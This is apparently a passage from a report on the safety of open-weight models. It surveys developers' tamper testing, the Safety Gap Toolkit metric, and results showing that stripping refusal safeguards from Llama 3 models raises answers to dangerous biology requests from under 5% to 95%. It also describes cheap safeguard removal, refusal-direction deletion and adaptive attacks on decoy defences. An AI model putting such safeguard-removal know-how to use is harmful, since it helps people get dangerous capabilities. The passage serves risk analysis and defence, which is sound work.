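Few developers report testing modified versions of their models before publishing the weights, even though people routinely modify popular models. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded model families released between January and October 2025. Only OpenAI's report on gpt-oss described tests of deliberate tampering, and a separate paper covered fine-tuning the model for harmful purposes. None of the ten reports mentioned training the model to resist tampering, while six at least mentioned removing unsafe material from training data.

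Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may have run tests without reporting them. Practice may also have changed since. For example, Z.AI didn't mention a staged release in its report on GLM-4.5, but it later released GLM-5.3 in stages. Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for deciding when to publish a model's weights, so one company can release a model that another would consider too dangerous.

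Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, offer software to make such testing easier. It estimates what they call effective dangerous capability by multiplying two numbers:

$$\text{share of dangerous requests answered}\times\text{accuracy on WMDP questions}.$$

The safety gap is how much this product changes when the safeguards are removed. The two factors come from separate tests because publishing dangerous questions with expert answers would be dangerous. The first test uses open-ended requests about biological, chemical and cyber attacks. The second uses the multiple-choice questions described in the previous section, which models rarely refuse. The software also checks whether the modified model still answers harmless questions well.

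In tests on Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, most of the original models answered fewer than 5% of the dangerous biology requests, while versions with the safeguards removed answered up to 95%. Accuracy on the biology questions rose with size, from about 55% to about 85%, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. The product of accuracy and the share of requests answered stayed below 0.05 for most of the original models. For a model with 85% accuracy, this product is 0.04 if it answers 5% of requests and 0.81 if it answers 95%. The gap therefore grows with the model's knowledge, and testing only the original models would miss most of the difference between a small model and a large one.

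The product is a rough proxy. A model that answers every question by guessing would get 0.25, because guesses are right a quarter of the time. Multiplying the two numbers also assumes a model is as accurate on dangerous requests as on the milder test questions, which Dombrowski and colleagues say may overstate the danger. They studied models with ordinary refusal training, so their results don't show how large the gap would be for a model built to resist tampering.

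### Cost, knowledge and the last move

Developers and attackers can need fairly similar amounts of computing time. The decoy defence takes only minutes, and Muhamed and colleagues put the trained defences they compared at 30 to 450 times that. Removing safeguards is cheap, and Sokhansanj cites a team that stripped most of them from a model with 70 billion parameters for under $200, using technology available in 2024.

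A developer must protect every new model and repeat the work after changing it, but one attacker can do the work for all the others by sharing the result. Defences also often make a model less useful, while Dombrowski and colleagues found that deleting the refusal direction barely affected the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions.

The developer also needs to know more than an attacker. A developer using CAFT has to identify the unwanted concepts inside the model, and one trying to reduce false refusals safely has to separate them from genuine refusals. An attacker doesn't have to understand why an edit works and can judge it by whether the model answers. Since late 2025, attackers haven't needed to know much about models, and a person who downloads the edited model only needs to install it. Restoring knowledge that a developer filtered out of the training data remains harder.

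The developer of an open-weight model has to choose a defence before release, and an attacker can then study it for as long as they like. The decoys, for example, held up much less well once attackers adapted to them, even when the attackers didn't retrain the model. A developer who learns of a successful attack can improve only the next release.

Taking down modified models only partly helps. 10a Labs found that other people had repackaged each original an average of 2.4 times, often under separate accounts and on separate sites. One account that held 936 of the copies has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but that doesn't affect copies people have already downloaded.

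When the weights stay private, the company moves last, because it can change the model or its filters after an attack.
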